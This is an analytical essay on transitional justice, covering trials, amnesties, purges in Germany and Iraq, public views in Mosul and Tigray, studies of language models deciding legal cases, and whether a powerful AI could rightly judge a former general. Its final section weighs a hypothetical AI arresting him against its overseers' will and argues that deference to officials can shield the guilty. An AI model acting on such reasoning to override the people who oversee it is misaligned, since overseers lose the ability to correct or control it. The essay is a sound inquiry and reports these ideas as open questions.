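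Researchers also measure trials in different ways. Many older studies recorded only whether a country had held any, so one trial counted the same as several hundred. Later studies improve on this by counting trials and convictions, but a count doesn't distinguish a careful prosecution from a show trial. Six of the 16 studies in Peters and Esala's review combined several measures into one, so nobody can tell from them whether trials, truth commissions or something else produced the results.

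### The selection problem

All these studies are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to hold trials. A country with honest judges and a loyal army can prosecute old crimes more easily than one on the edge of another war, and it would probably have stayed at peace even without trials.

Suppose 50 countries are stable, with a 10% risk of renewed war, and 50 are fragile, with a 50% risk. Trials have no effect on either risk, but 40 of the stable countries hold them and only 10 of the fragile ones do. War then returns in 9 of the 50 countries with trials (4 stable and 5 fragile) and in 21 of the 50 without (1 stable and 20 fragile). Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for stability would conclude that trials cut the risk by more than half.

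Selection can also make trials look worse than they are. Victims demand trials most strongly where the abuses were worst, and those countries may remain violent for other reasons. Amnesties may likewise get the blame for trouble that a dangerous old army would have caused anyway.

The 2019 study made the most detailed attempt to deal with this. It used three main methods:

- It gave more weight to comparisons between similar countries. For trials, this meant countries with similar human-rights records, judicial independence and numbers of neighbours holding trials, and whose old regimes had ended in similar ways.
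- It compared each country with itself over time. If one country had always had better judges than another, that difference could not produce the result.
- It took account of the previous year's level of abuse and the number of years since the transition, in case conditions were improving anyway.

The researchers also estimated that, to explain away their findings, an unmeasured influence would have to account for several times as much of the selection as everything they had measured. That is reassuring if they measured the most important influences, but less so if they missed one that matters far more than the others.

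None of these methods fully accounts for other changes that happen at the same time as the trials. A new government might retrain the police and prosecute the old regime's torturers in the same year. Torture would then fall as the number of trials rose, even if the training caused the entire drop.

López and Dancy also compared each country with itself over time, and controlled for past violence, wealth and population. But they mainly used a running total of trials, which can only rise. If polarization also rose in many democracies for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the media, it would rise alongside the total. They did not control for a general trend over time, so the link between trials and polarization may be partly a coincidence. A country that is already divided could also hold more trials because each side wants to prosecute the other.

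Olsen and colleagues corrected for regional differences and other selection effects, but 91 transitions are few to divide among so many combinations of measures. The TJET team's 25% and the World Bank's 70% and 65% are estimates with other factors held constant, and researchers can hold constant only the factors they have measured. Total victory in a war, for example, makes it easier to try the losing side's leaders and may also leave that side's supporters angrier. Peters and Esala conclude that researchers in this field usually cannot claim to have found causes. TJET's *Is the global decline of democracy a failure of transitional justice?* (2025) likewise warns that the answers in the team's policy briefs are not final.

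Despite these doubts, the evidence gives little support to the view that trials usually cause new atrocities. If they did, the effect should have appeared in the 2019 study or among the 99 countries, unless the selection of stable countries hid it in both. It is plausible, but much less certain, that trials prevent war, and putting leaders on trial soon after a war may be an exception.

### If an AI could prevent a new war

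All the countries in these studies could go back to war. An AI that controlled enforcement might be able to prevent that directly, by disarming militias or blocking a coup before it began. The nearest human parallel is a peacekeeping force. *Conflict Recurrence* (Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers, 2016) found that wars are much less likely to return when peacekeepers guarantee the agreement. Unlike peacekeepers, a powerful AI might never withdraw or lose a battle. Applying the research to such an AI therefore requires asking why trials and amnesties affect peace.

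Trials may work by deterring future abuse, but deterrence would matter little if the AI could stop another massacre. Sikkink argues that trials also teach people that abuse is unacceptable, a lesson they would still need if they one day had to govern themselves without the AI's protection. A conviction might teach this without a prison term, since guilty verdicts in the 2019 study were associated with less state violence regardless of the sentence.

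Another explanation is that trials and amnesties affect spoilers, the people who might use violence to wreck a peace. Trials can imprison some of them but can also provoke those who are still free, while amnesties give them a reason to stay calm. These effects depend on the spoilers' ability to start a war. If the AI took away that ability, trials would no longer carry the danger that Snyder and Vinjamuri saw in them, and a government would not need an amnesty to feel safe enough to allow protests.

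An AI that prevented war would still leave people with grievances. The title of Loyle and Appel's article refers to both "motivations and opportunities", and such an AI would remove only the opportunities. Gates and colleagues see recurring conflict as a symptom of unaddressed grievances. The families of the 300 prisoners might have no way to take revenge and still feel that the country had abandoned them. Reparations, or the return of the bodies, could therefore do some good even where war was impossible, although the TJET team found only a weak link between reparations and peace.

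The finding about polarization is also more likely to apply to trials run by an AI than the findings about war, because people can resent a verdict even if they are unarmed. Guatemala's Foundation Against Terrorism did its damage by filing criminal complaints. If an AI tried the general, his supporters might form a movement against the AI itself, and it would be wrong for the AI to suppress peaceful opposition. Trying people from every side by the same standard might make his supporters feel less persecuted, if they believed the standard was the same.

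The World Bank study also found that countries that wrote a new constitution after a conflict had a rate of renewed war about 60% lower. Adding particular human-rights protections to the text made no reliable difference. The researchers think the benefit comes from former enemies working together on new rules. Selection could explain much of this too, since enemies who can agree on a constitution are probably less likely to fight. But if working together does help, an AI could not provide that benefit by writing an excellent constitution and imposing it. The same may be true of a settlement about old crimes. A country might avoid war for thirty years while an AI decided every case, but its people might then have no practice in settling such disputes if the AI ever stepped back.

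## What wide purges and collective punishment cost

Trials reach few people, but many took part when the general had 300 prisoners killed. Clerks typed the lists, drivers brought the prisoners, soldiers fired, and neighbours may have informed on some of the dead. An AI that read the whole archive could name and act against everyone involved. Several countries have judged very large numbers of people on poor evidence, but none has ever done so with evidence this good.

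### Denazification in western Germany

After 1945 the Allies set out to remove Nazis from German public life. The top leaders went on trial at Nuremberg. For everyone else the main tool was a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*, which people had to complete if they wanted an influential job. A widely used American version had 131 questions, many of them about membership of the Nazi Party and related organisations, and anyone who lied risked a military tribunal. More than 20 million people filled in at least one form, which probably made the *Fragebogen* the largest survey in history up to then (Dack 2023, *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany*).

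At first the Americans judged people mainly by how early they had joined and how high they had risen. Members of the SS and the Gestapo faced automatic arrest, and other suspects could do only menial work in government until they cleared themselves. *Denazification in Retrospect* (Boehling, 2009) explains that finding out why each person had joined would have taken time, skilled investigators and witnesses, all of which the Americans were short of.

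Even with this crude test they fell far behind, and in March 1946 they handed the work to German tribunals. These sorted people into major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and the exonerated. The accused could submit references, and respectable people would vouch for almost anyone. Germans nicknamed the references *Persilscheine*, after a washing powder, because they made people look clean.

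The denazification law applied to 3,623,112 people in the American zone, according to GHDI's *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*, part of an online collection of German historical documents. Amnesties released about 2.5 million of them. The tribunals handled 950,126 cases and put only 2.5% of those people, roughly 24,000, in the two most serious categories. The West German interior ministry warned that its statistics were inadequate, especially for comparing zones.

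The tribunals' results were unfair because they dealt with many minor Nazis first and left the serious cases for later. By then the United States wanted German help against the Soviet Union and had lost interest in punishment. By late 1947 the tribunals were downgrading people from the second-highest category to followers, often without a fine, while lesser Nazis had already received much heavier penalties. Germans called this the "mercy of late denazification". An AI could avoid this unfairness by judging all the cases at once.

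Many Germans also opposed parts of denazification. In an American military government survey in December 1946, 34% of Germans were satisfied with denazification and 32% were dissatisfied. According to GHDI, 62% opposed barring former party members from their old jobs. A quarter wanted a clearer distinction between activists and followers.

Most of those who had lost their posts soon got them back, and in the 1950s West Germany restored many officials' jobs and pensions. Boehling describes a "community of the aggrieved", in which people the tribunals had fined or interned often received more sympathy than those the Nazis had persecuted. Germans who had served on the tribunals had trouble finding work afterwards. But there was no serious neo-Nazi backlash, and she thinks that prosperity and the return of former Nazis to normal life made democracy easier to accept.

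Dack thinks historians have judged the questionnaire too harshly. It permanently ended many Nazi careers and made millions of ordinary people account for what they had done. It also encouraged them to denounce one another and to rehearse a cleaned-up story of their own lives. Defeat, occupation and economic recovery all helped make Nazism taboo in West Germany, and nobody can say how much the questionnaire added.

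### The removal of Baath Party members in Iraq

American planners used denazification as their model in Iraq. In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed the country after the invasion, dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party and banned them from public employment. It also dismissed full members of any rank who held senior management posts, including in schools and hospitals.

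Party rank was a bad test of guilt. Many Iraqis had joined the party because a job required it, to get better health care, or out of fear. Dougherty (2014), in *De-Ba`thification in Iraq*, points out that the ban therefore punished people who had abused nobody and spared some abusers. There was no official list of members, so the authorities relied on pay records and on what other people said.

The planners also did not know how many people they were dismissing. American intelligence expected the ban on the top ranks to affect about 20,000 people. The Iraqi commission that took over the purge later estimated that the party had about 400,000 full members in 2003, including 65,000 at "top level", according to the UK Home Office. The 20,000 and 65,000 figures may be based on different definitions of a senior member.

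The loss of skilled staff was worst in education. ICTJ's *Iraq’s De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (2013) reports that the education ministry had dismissed 16,149 people by June 2004. Schools suffered so badly that the occupation authority ordered many of the dismissed staff reinstated.

Sunni Arabs had dominated the Baath Party's upper ranks, so the purge fell mostly on them, even though the rule never mentioned religion. Politicians soon learned to discredit Sunni rivals by calling them Baathists. Before the 2010 election, the commission in charge disqualified more than 500 candidates and gave them three days to appeal instead of the 30 that the law allowed. The two men best known for running the purge were candidates on a rival list. A 2008 reform had let many former members return to work or collect pensions, but no law ever set an end date for the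 process.

Accounts differ on how much the purge strengthened the insurgency. Dougherty argues that it gave the insurgents a ready supply of recruits. But a week after ordering the purge, the authority also disbanded the army, and the two orders left hundreds of thousands of people without work in a very weak economy. Looting, failing public services and the occupation itself also angered people. Andy Bearpark, the authority's director of operations, later said he thought critics exaggerated some of the purge's effects, though he admitted he had no evidence. The purge very probably made the violence worse, but its effect can't be separated from that of disbanding the army.

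ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) concludes that a country should vet people based on their conduct, for a limited time, and through a body protected from electoral politics. An AI could easily follow the first recommendation, but whether it could follow the other two depends on who controls it.

### Secret informers in Eastern Europe

The communist governments of Eastern Europe left behind both well-known officials and secret informers. Monika Nalepa's *After Authoritarianism* (2022) distinguishes purges, which fire people who served the old regime openly, from "transparency mechanisms", which reveal people who worked for it in secret. Nalepa counts lustration as a transparency mechanism, though the word usually has a broader meaning.

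Nalepa thinks it is more important to expose secret collaborators than to fire known party officials, partly because the former can be blackmailed. If a minister once informed on his friends, whoever holds his file can threaten to release it unless he votes as they want. A man who ran the local party office can't be blackmailed over it because the whole town already knows, and voters can decide for themselves whether to trust him. If the state fires him, it also loses what he knows about running a town.

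Poland relied mainly on exposure. Officials had to declare any links with the communist secret services without knowing what the archives held, and investigators checked their statements against the files. An official could get into trouble for lying about links that the state would have tolerated if he had declared them. The chapter *Lustration as a trust-building mechanism?* argues that this was in principle the best remedy for a country whose citizens trusted neither their institutions nor their politicians. In practice it could be very slow. One judge filled in his statement in 1998, and the proceedings over it began only in 2006.

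Czechoslovakia's 1991 law covered both officials who had served openly and people who had collaborated in secret. Several hundred thousand people needed a certificate showing they were neither, but only a few per cent failed to get one, and the state did not lose its teachers and managers as Iraq did.

But the secret police had written the evidence. Officers sometimes listed people they had only hoped to recruit, and they destroyed many files in 1989. An AI could compare a file with payments, letters and other reports, but if an officer's note is the only surviving record, careful reading won't reveal whether he lied.

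An AI could also expose every informer, including those who never held a public post. Blackmail of these people endangers the state much less than blackmail of officials, and exposing them may do more harm to private life. A woman might learn that her husband reported on her for ten years. She may have a right to read her own file, as with the graves, but that is no reason to publish it to her neighbours.

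### What people in Mosul thought collaborators deserved

Between 2014 and 2017, the armed group Islamic State ruled more than 5 million Iraqis. Its bureaucracy employed thousands of civilians, many of whom had done the same jobs for the Iraqi government. After its defeat, Iraq prosecuted people for membership or association, without having to prove a specific violent act. Trials often took less than ten minutes, and about 98% ended in conviction. One woman received a three-year sentence for cooking for her husband and his fellow fighters.

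In *Retribution or Reconciliation?*, Kao and Revkin (2021) asked residents of Mosul how they would punish imaginary collaborators with the Islamic State, which had governed the city for three years. They varied what each collaborator had done and whether he or she had done it willingly. Residents chose from a five-point scale of punishments that included community service, prison and death.

On average, residents chose a punishment nearly three points lighter for someone who had only paid taxes to the group than for a fighter, about the difference between six months of community service and execution. They treated a willing taxpayer as harshly as a cook or a fighter's wife who had acted unwillingly. Residents who had suffered violence wanted more revenge, but Kao and Revkin stress that whether an act seemed voluntary mattered much more. The public was more forgiving on average than the Iraqi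 state.

Revkin and Kao (2022), in *No Peace Without Punishment?*, asked 1,458 residents whether they would let a non-violent collaborator return to their neighbourhood after a punishment that the researchers assigned at random. Residents were no more willing to accept a collaborator who had served fifteen years in prison than one who had received no punishment. Six months of community service made them slightly more willing. Of those who at first refused, 15% said they would change their minds if a tribal or religious leader asked them to, or if the person completed a rehabilitation programme.

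A newer experiment, *The irredeemability of the past* (2026), casts doubt on that last result. It surveyed 4,592 Iraqis in communities where displaced people accused of collaboration were returning or settling. What the accused had done strongly affected whether people wanted reconciliation or revenge, but attempts at redemption made little or no difference unless the person had helped to fight Islamic State. The newer experiment is probably the better guide, because people who have just refused may agree to a direct request partly out of politeness.

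All three experiments suggest that people care about what each individual did, and rank and membership are poor guides to that. The experiments asked about hypothetical people, though, and someone may be kinder to a cook in a survey than to one who moves in next door. An AI that followed the views of Mosul's residents would have to know who had acted under threat, and threats often leave no record.

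### Syria after Assad

Syria's rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government dissolved his army, security agencies and Baath Party the following month, but its courts have so far judged very few people. In August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence. AFP's *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026) calls this the first such ruling under the new leaders. His seven co-defendants also received death sentences, but only one of them, the former security chief Atef Najib, was in the courtroom.

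The trial took place in a civilian court, partly in public, with witnesses and defence lawyers. But the International Bar Association's *Conviction of senior Assad officials a significant step for justice in Syria* reports complaints that it was rushed, that the absent defendants seemed to have no lawyers, and that Syria's penal code does not define crimes against humanity. Syrian law does require a retrial if the police later catch someone convicted in absentia.

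The same court sentenced another defendant to 15 years in October, according to Alsaidi (2026) in *Fourth Criminal Court issues 15-year sentence in transitional justice case*. By early December, Damascus courts had judged ten figures from the old regime, and officials were still drafting a law on trials, compensation, institutional reform and remembrance, according to Knesawi's (2026) report for the state news agency, *Şam’dan Dünyaya Uzanan Davalarda Devrik Rejimin Önde Gelen İsimleri Adalet Karşısında*.

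In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the forces of Syria's new government, fighters on the government's side took revenge outside the courts, killing many hundreds of Alawite civilians, members of Assad's religious minority. Most of the victims had held no power under him. An AI that controlled enforcement could have stopped those killings, and preventing such revenge may be the most useful thing it could do in the first months after a dictatorship falls.

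### Mistakes when judging a million people

Better evidence would have reduced many of the harms of the purges in Germany and Iraq. An AI could look at what people did instead of what they had joined, and check accusations instead of trusting tips. But even a very accurate judge makes many mistakes when it judges a whole population.

Suppose an AI judges 1 million people, of whom 5% are guilty, and reaches the right verdict 99% of the time for both the guilty and the innocent. It condemns 49,500 of the 50,000 guilty people and 9,500 of the 950,000 innocent people. About one in six of the people it condemns is therefore innocent.

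| Accuracy | Guilty people condemned | Innocent people condemned | Innocent share of the condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 68% |
| 99% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 49,950 | 950 | 2% |

The problem is worse for rare crimes. If only 0.5% of the million were guilty, a judge with 99% accuracy would condemn 4,950 guilty people and 9,950 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the condemned would be innocent. Ordinary courts avoid some of these errors because the police normally bring only people they have reason to suspect. An AI that searched everyone's past would remove that protection.

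If a second judge, also 99% accurate, reviewed everyone the first had condemned, the number of innocent people condemned would fall from 9,500 to 95, and only 495 more of the guilty would escape. These figures hold only if the two judges make their mistakes independently. Two copies of the same model would probably both accept the same forged document as genuine. A human court that hears the accused person's account might make more mistakes than the AI, but it would be useful as the second judge because its mistakes would be different.

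### When every verdict is right

Even if the AI made no mistakes, it would have 50,000 guilty people to deal with, and some of the problems seen in Germany and Iraq would remain.

Wide purges also remove people whose skills are needed. A hospital director who reported colleagues to the secret police may be the only person who knows how to keep the hospital running, and dismissing her hurts patients whether or not she deserves it. A powerful AI could perhaps run the hospital itself. That would solve the staffing problem, but if the AI replaced every manager, judge and engineer it found guilty, its own verdicts would soon leave it running most of the country.

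Punishment also harms families. Iraqi courts sentenced some wives and children of Islamic State members to life in prison, which an accurate judge would never do. But even when a father is rightly imprisoned, his child loses him and his wages, and neighbours may shun the household. If each of the 50,000 had four close relatives, 200,000 people would suffer for something they did not do. An AI could replace the wages, but it could do much less to stop the shunning.

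Those relatives and the guilty together number 250,000, a quarter of the population in the example. If most of them belonged to one region or religion, as with Iraq's Sunnis, the rest of that group might well feel under attack even though every verdict was correct. Millions of aggrieved West Germans came to accept democracy partly because they got their jobs back. An AI that never relented would give aggrieved people no such reason to accept the new order, and if it could stop any rebellion, it might not notice or care how many people hated it.

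These harms grow with the number of people punished, so they are a much stronger reason not to punish everyone who helped the general than not to try the general himself. A driver who took prisoners to the pit may deserve some blame, especially if he knew what would happen there. The AI could ask him where he drove, tell the families what he said, and still let him keep his job and pension.

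## Who would have the right to judge

The general could admit everything and still ask why an AI should judge him. He could be asking whether people would accept the AI's judgment, which surveys and experiments can partly answer, or whether the AI would be entitled to judge him at all. A court can have public trust without the right to judge, or the right without the trust. The public may trust a popular dictator's courts even though they have no right to try his critics, while a fair court may have that right in a region where nobody trusts it.

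### Which courts people trust

From 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia's government fought forces from the northern region of Tigray in a war that killed around 600,000 civilians, by one estimate. Pham, Metekia and colleagues (2023), in *Ethiopia Peace and Justice Survey 2023*, asked 6,689 randomly chosen adults across the country what should happen next. Of these, 92% said it would be unacceptable to hold no trials, and 90% said the same of paying no reparations. But while 76% thought trials were necessary for violence since 2018, only 36% thought so for the dictatorship and civil war of 1974 to 1991, which are closer in age to the general's crime.

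They also disagreed about who should hold the trials. Nationally, 64% preferred Ethiopian courts, either the existing ones or a new special court. In Tigray, only 2% chose the existing courts and 3% a new Ethiopian one, while 87% wanted a UN tribunal or a court with both Ethiopian and foreign judges. The government had already dismissed both international options in a January 2023 policy paper, according to the Simon-Skjodt Center for the Prevention of Genocide.

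Only 3% of Tigrayans trusted the Ethiopian justice system. Across the country, people who distrusted it mostly complained that judges were not independent, but 44% mentioned the system's involvement in the violence. *Why Transitional Justice for Tigray Is a Fiction* (2025) argues that survivors see state institutions as extensions of the structures that made their suffering possible.

Nobody asked Tigrayans about an AI judge. They might welcome one as another kind of outsider, but they would surely want to know who controlled it. If the federal government controlled it, most would probably trust it no more than they trust the federal courts.

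How a court or commission treats victims also affects whether people think its decision is fair. The political scientist James Gibson tested this in *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004) with about 3,700 South Africans. Each heard a story about a man who receives amnesty for a bombing, with four details varied at random, and then judged whether the victims' families had been treated fairly.

| Detail of the story | Judged it fair when the story included this | Judged it fair when it did not |
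|---|---|---|
| The government compensates the families | 34.9% | 13.9% |
| The families can tell their story | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| The families receive an apology | 28.5% | 20.2% |
| Phillip's own family shames him | 24.1% | 24.6% |

Compensation helped most, and a powerful AI could easily provide it. It could also make sure that every family had a hearing. But even with compensation, 63% thought the families had been treated unfairly. The experiment is a poor guide to how much a prison sentence would have changed that, because Phillip's "punishment" was only shame, as Hagan and Kutnjak Ivković (2006) objected in a review of *Overcoming Apartheid*.

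### Victor's justice

The best-known complaint about who judges is that the winners of a conflict try the losers and ignore their own crimes. Judges from the four powers that had defeated Germany tried the leading Nazis at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. The Soviet Union, one of those powers, had invaded Poland in 1939 and later murdered thousands of captured Polish officers in and around the Katyn forest. At the trial, Soviet prosecutors tried to blame the Germans for that massacre.

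The Nuremberg judges acquitted three defendants. They also declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rules of submarine warfare, partly because the American navy had fought similarly in the Pacific. The accusation of victor's justice is therefore more convincing as a complaint about who escaped trial than about those who were tried.

In November 2025, a court in Bangladesh sentenced the former prime minister Sheikh Hasina to death in her absence over the killing of protesters the year before. Her own government had set up the court to try crimes from the 1971 war, and had hanged several of her opponents after the court convicted them. She now called the court rigged, but that does little to show she was innocent, because UN investigators had separately concluded that political leaders directed the violence against the protesters.

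An AI that gained power with one side's help would face the same charge. It could answer much of the charge by investigating crimes on every side, including any by the people who built it. The judges at Nuremberg could not do this because the Allies had limited the court to Axis crimes.

### What people think of AI judges

Researchers began testing public attitudes to machine judges before today's models existed. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people generally thought a machine's proceedings less fair than a human judge's, though in some circumstances they rated the two equally fair.

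*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing a compromise in which a human decides after seeing a machine's recommendation. The study asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Putting a human in charge removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions, even when that human hardly checked the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a judge who approves whatever the machine recommends makes a bad system look respectable.

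That finding matters because judges already use AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 American federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work. In Shenzhen, China, courts use a language model at 85 steps of the legal process, covering almost all civil and commercial cases. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists two worries about that system, that judges will rely on it too much and that it is unclear who is responsible for its errors.

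People who distrust human courts may be more open to a machine. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which ethnic and racial minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, although people overall preferred human judges. That is some reason to think Tigrayans might accept an AI judge, but they have just come out of a war with their own government, so the American finding may not apply to them.

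Critics also doubt that a machine can make anyone feel heard. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot do this because they only compute. An experiment on public policy suggests that AI can at least help people listen to each other. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences and showed them to participants alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who explored the experiences saw the process as more legitimate. Losing an argument about policy is much easier to bear than seeing your father's killer go home, so a murder victim's relatives might react differently.

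### How AI models decide cases

Momčilo Perišić, the chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, sent support to Bosnian Serb forces that were killing Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding their crimes. In 2013 its appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn later gave an altered version of the appeal to 31 American federal judges. Half received an earlier ruling supporting the conviction, and half received one supporting acquittal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, or a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, but it influenced the judges more than the earlier ruling did.

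In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, the human judges upheld the unrepentant Serb's conviction every time but the repentant Croat's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the Serb's conviction 96% of the time and the Croat's 100% of the time. Only about eight judges saw each version, so their percentages are rough. Law students who had taken the same test decided much as GPT-4o did.

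Posner and Saran repeated the test with GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Llama 4 Scout and one run of GPT-4.1 did favour the repentant defendant.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman was terribly injured in a car crash, and the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. One allowed her $750,000 for pain and similar harms, while the other limited her to $250,000.

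| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 American federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The human judges tended to avoid the limit, perhaps because they thought it unjust to the injured woman. One of the legal tests was also vague enough to allow more than one answer, so some of the decisions counted as departures from the law may have been reasonable readings of it.

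In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran doubt that following rules strictly makes the models better judges. They argue that the model decided like law students, so anyone who thinks it a better judge than the professionals must also think the students better. But the students may have been better in this case. The professionals were harsher towards a Serb who insulted the court, which is what a defendant who complains of victor's justice fears. A model that ignored the Serb's insults would be fairer to him.

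In other cases strictness could let the guilty go free. If the general's country had a time limit on prosecuting murder and it had expired, a strict judge would release him, while a more flexible one might look for a way around it. Telling an AI to be flexible may not help much either. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it still wrote that later work for reconciliation did not outweigh the gravity of the crimes. When they told it to reason like a judge who cares about consequences, it gave new reasons for the same verdict.

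These models are well behind the newest ones, and each study used a single case with settled facts. The studies show that an AI can apply a given law consistently, which would help prevent favouritism, but somebody still has to decide which law it applies to a forty-year-old massacre.

### Standing to blame

Even if the public trusted an AI and its verdicts were accurate, it would also need standing to have the right to judge. A thief, for example, lacks the standing to lecture another thief about honesty. Philosophers usually connect standing with belonging to the same moral community as the wrongdoer, having no part in the wrong, and being held to the rules one applies to others.

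Blame normally assumes some relationship with the wrongdoer. On Duff's theory, a criminal answers to his fellow citizens, so the general's compatriots may call him to account for breaking their laws in a way that a passing tourist may not. A massacre may be an exception, because many people think everyone on earth has some right to condemn one, which is a common defence of international courts. But an AI is neither a citizen nor a human being. It might belong to the moral community in a looser sense if it can offer reasons, understand other people's and admit when it is wrong. Its makers may be a foreign company with no special relationship to the general's victims. An elected government of his own country most easily meets the requirement of a relationship, and it could use an AI to examine evidence, as it uses a forensic laboratory.

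The AI has much better standing to judge when it comes to complicity. It did not exist when the general gave his order, so it is less complicit than any institution that served his regime. But the people behind it may be complicit. A foreign government that offers its AI to the country may once have sold the general his weapons, and the ministry that runs the AI may employ his old colleagues. If these people choose which files the AI opens, it judges on their behalf, and the general can fairly object. The objection is much weaker if the AI opens their files too. An AI would also have little standing to condemn people for plotting a coup if it had taken power in one itself.

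It is harder to see how a very powerful AI could answer to the same rules as everyone else. A judge who takes bribes can go to prison, but if the AI wrongly imprisoned 300 people, there might be nobody able to hold it to account. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a related problem, which he called the "retribution gap". When a robot does serious harm, people want to punish someone, but the robot is not a fit target, and its makers may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. If the robot is the judge, nobody can punish it for wronging the defendant. The AI could agree to inspections, appeals and even shutdown, but once it controlled all enforcement, nobody could make it keep that agreement, just as nobody could make it honor an amnesty. A government that uses an AI can more easily be held to the same rules as everyone else, provided that voters and courts can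 still remove the officials responsible.

Lack of standing does not make the general innocent. Few people think the Allies should have freed the defendants at Nuremberg because the Soviet Union, one of the Allies, had massacred Polish prisoners at Katyn. If courts needed a clean record to hold trials, there would be hardly any trials for mass murder. Standing also matters less for some actions than for others. A man with a criminal record may be badly placed to condemn a murderer, but he may still stop a murder or tell the police where a body is. An AI with doubtful standing could likewise protect people and find graves, even if it should leave the condemning to someone else.

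### Would superior wisdom be enough?

Someone might reply that an AI with better moral judgment than ours needs no other qualification. Price and Vold think that safety requires machines to be ethically as well as intellectually superhuman, and that people will therefore have to give them "moral authority". They expect human experts to lose some discretion as a result. For example, an AI that allocated hospital resources more fairly than senior doctors do would take some of those decisions away from the doctors.

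Moral authority can mean that people should believe what the AI tells them about right and wrong, or that the AI has the right to force them to comply. It could have the first kind of authority without the second, just as we may have good reason to trust an adviser who has no right to lock anybody up.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act on the reasons they already have more successfully by following it than by deciding for themselves. A wise AI might pass that test easily. But Raz also thought the test isn't enough in matters where it is more important for people to make their own decision than to make the best one. Choosing whom to marry is an example.

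A country may also have the right to decide how to deal with its own crimes. *Transition, Amnesty, and Social Trust* (Pensky, 2008) opens with a quotation to the effect that self-government would mean little if a political community could not decide how to respond when someone breaks its laws. This is a good reason for an AI to leave the general's sentence to his fellow citizens if they can debate it freely, but not if his friends decide and the victims' families have no say.

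### Three ways to divide the work

An AI could itself judge the general and carry out the sentence. It would owe him no favours, and it could hold his enemies to the same standard. However, it would be investigator, prosecutor, judge and jailer. Courts separate those jobs so that other people can catch one person's mistake. This arrangement also depends most on the AI having standing to judge, and the evidence on public attitudes suggests that people would find it the least fair.

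Alternatively, the AI could assemble the evidence and recommend a verdict to a human court, where a judge would decide. People seem to find this fair even when the judge does almost nothing, so public approval is a bad test of whether the judge has actually reviewed the evidence. If the AI's case rested on four million documents, the judge might have little choice but to trust the AI.

Some precautions would help. Judges could write down a provisional view before they see the AI's recommendation. The general's lawyers could have their own AI, preferably a different model. Courts could publish how often judges reject the AI's advice. If judges never rejected it in a thousand cases, the public would have reason to ask whether they were really checking it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that the process behind any AI output a court relies on must be transparent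 and open to challenge.

The AI could also limit itself to evidence and safety. It would guard the archives, protect witnesses and stop anyone from killing the general in revenge. It would give what it found to prosecutors, defence lawyers and families without recommending a verdict or sentence. This role requires the least standing because it involves no condemnation. It would also suit a divided country such as Ethiopia, because the AI could give the same files to a national court and a UN tribunal without deciding which deserved people's trust.

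Even this limited role would give the AI a good deal of influence. It would have to choose which graves to search first, and if it fully proved 300 killings, a court would have little left to decide except whether to accept the general's excuses and how to sentence him. But philosophers and relatives disagree most about those questions, so it makes sense to leave them to people.

### When human control protects the guilty

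AI developers already publish rules about how their models should treat human control. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under this constitution, the models should generally avoid undermining appropriate human oversight, even when this conflicts with their other aims, including ethical ones, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it. The models may still disagree, or refuse to help with something they think is wrong.

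Anthropic wrote those rules for the current stage of AI development, not for an AI that governs a country. In the general's case, they would stop a model from arresting him against the will of the people who legitimately oversee it. The model could still tell those people they were making a mistake, and could refuse to destroy his file.

It also matters who writes such rules. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* (2026), a loosely argued post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no outside body reviewed Anthropic's constitution and that the company can change it whenever it likes. The post recommends a process closer to Ireland's on abortion, where 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence and made recommendations before voters changed the law in a referendum. A similar assembly, with victims' families among the witnesses, could decide in advance what an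 AI may do about old crimes. That would be a better basis for the AI's role than even a thoughtful company policy.

The strongest argument against leaving these decisions to humans is that humans have often protected killers. South African prosecutors took very few of the truth commission's 300 cases to court, and Ethiopia's government rejected the kinds of court that most Tigrayans wanted. If the general's friends still ran the justice ministry, an AI that always deferred to the ministry would help him escape justice. It might even make matters worse, because a complete index of the evidence would show officials which files to hide.

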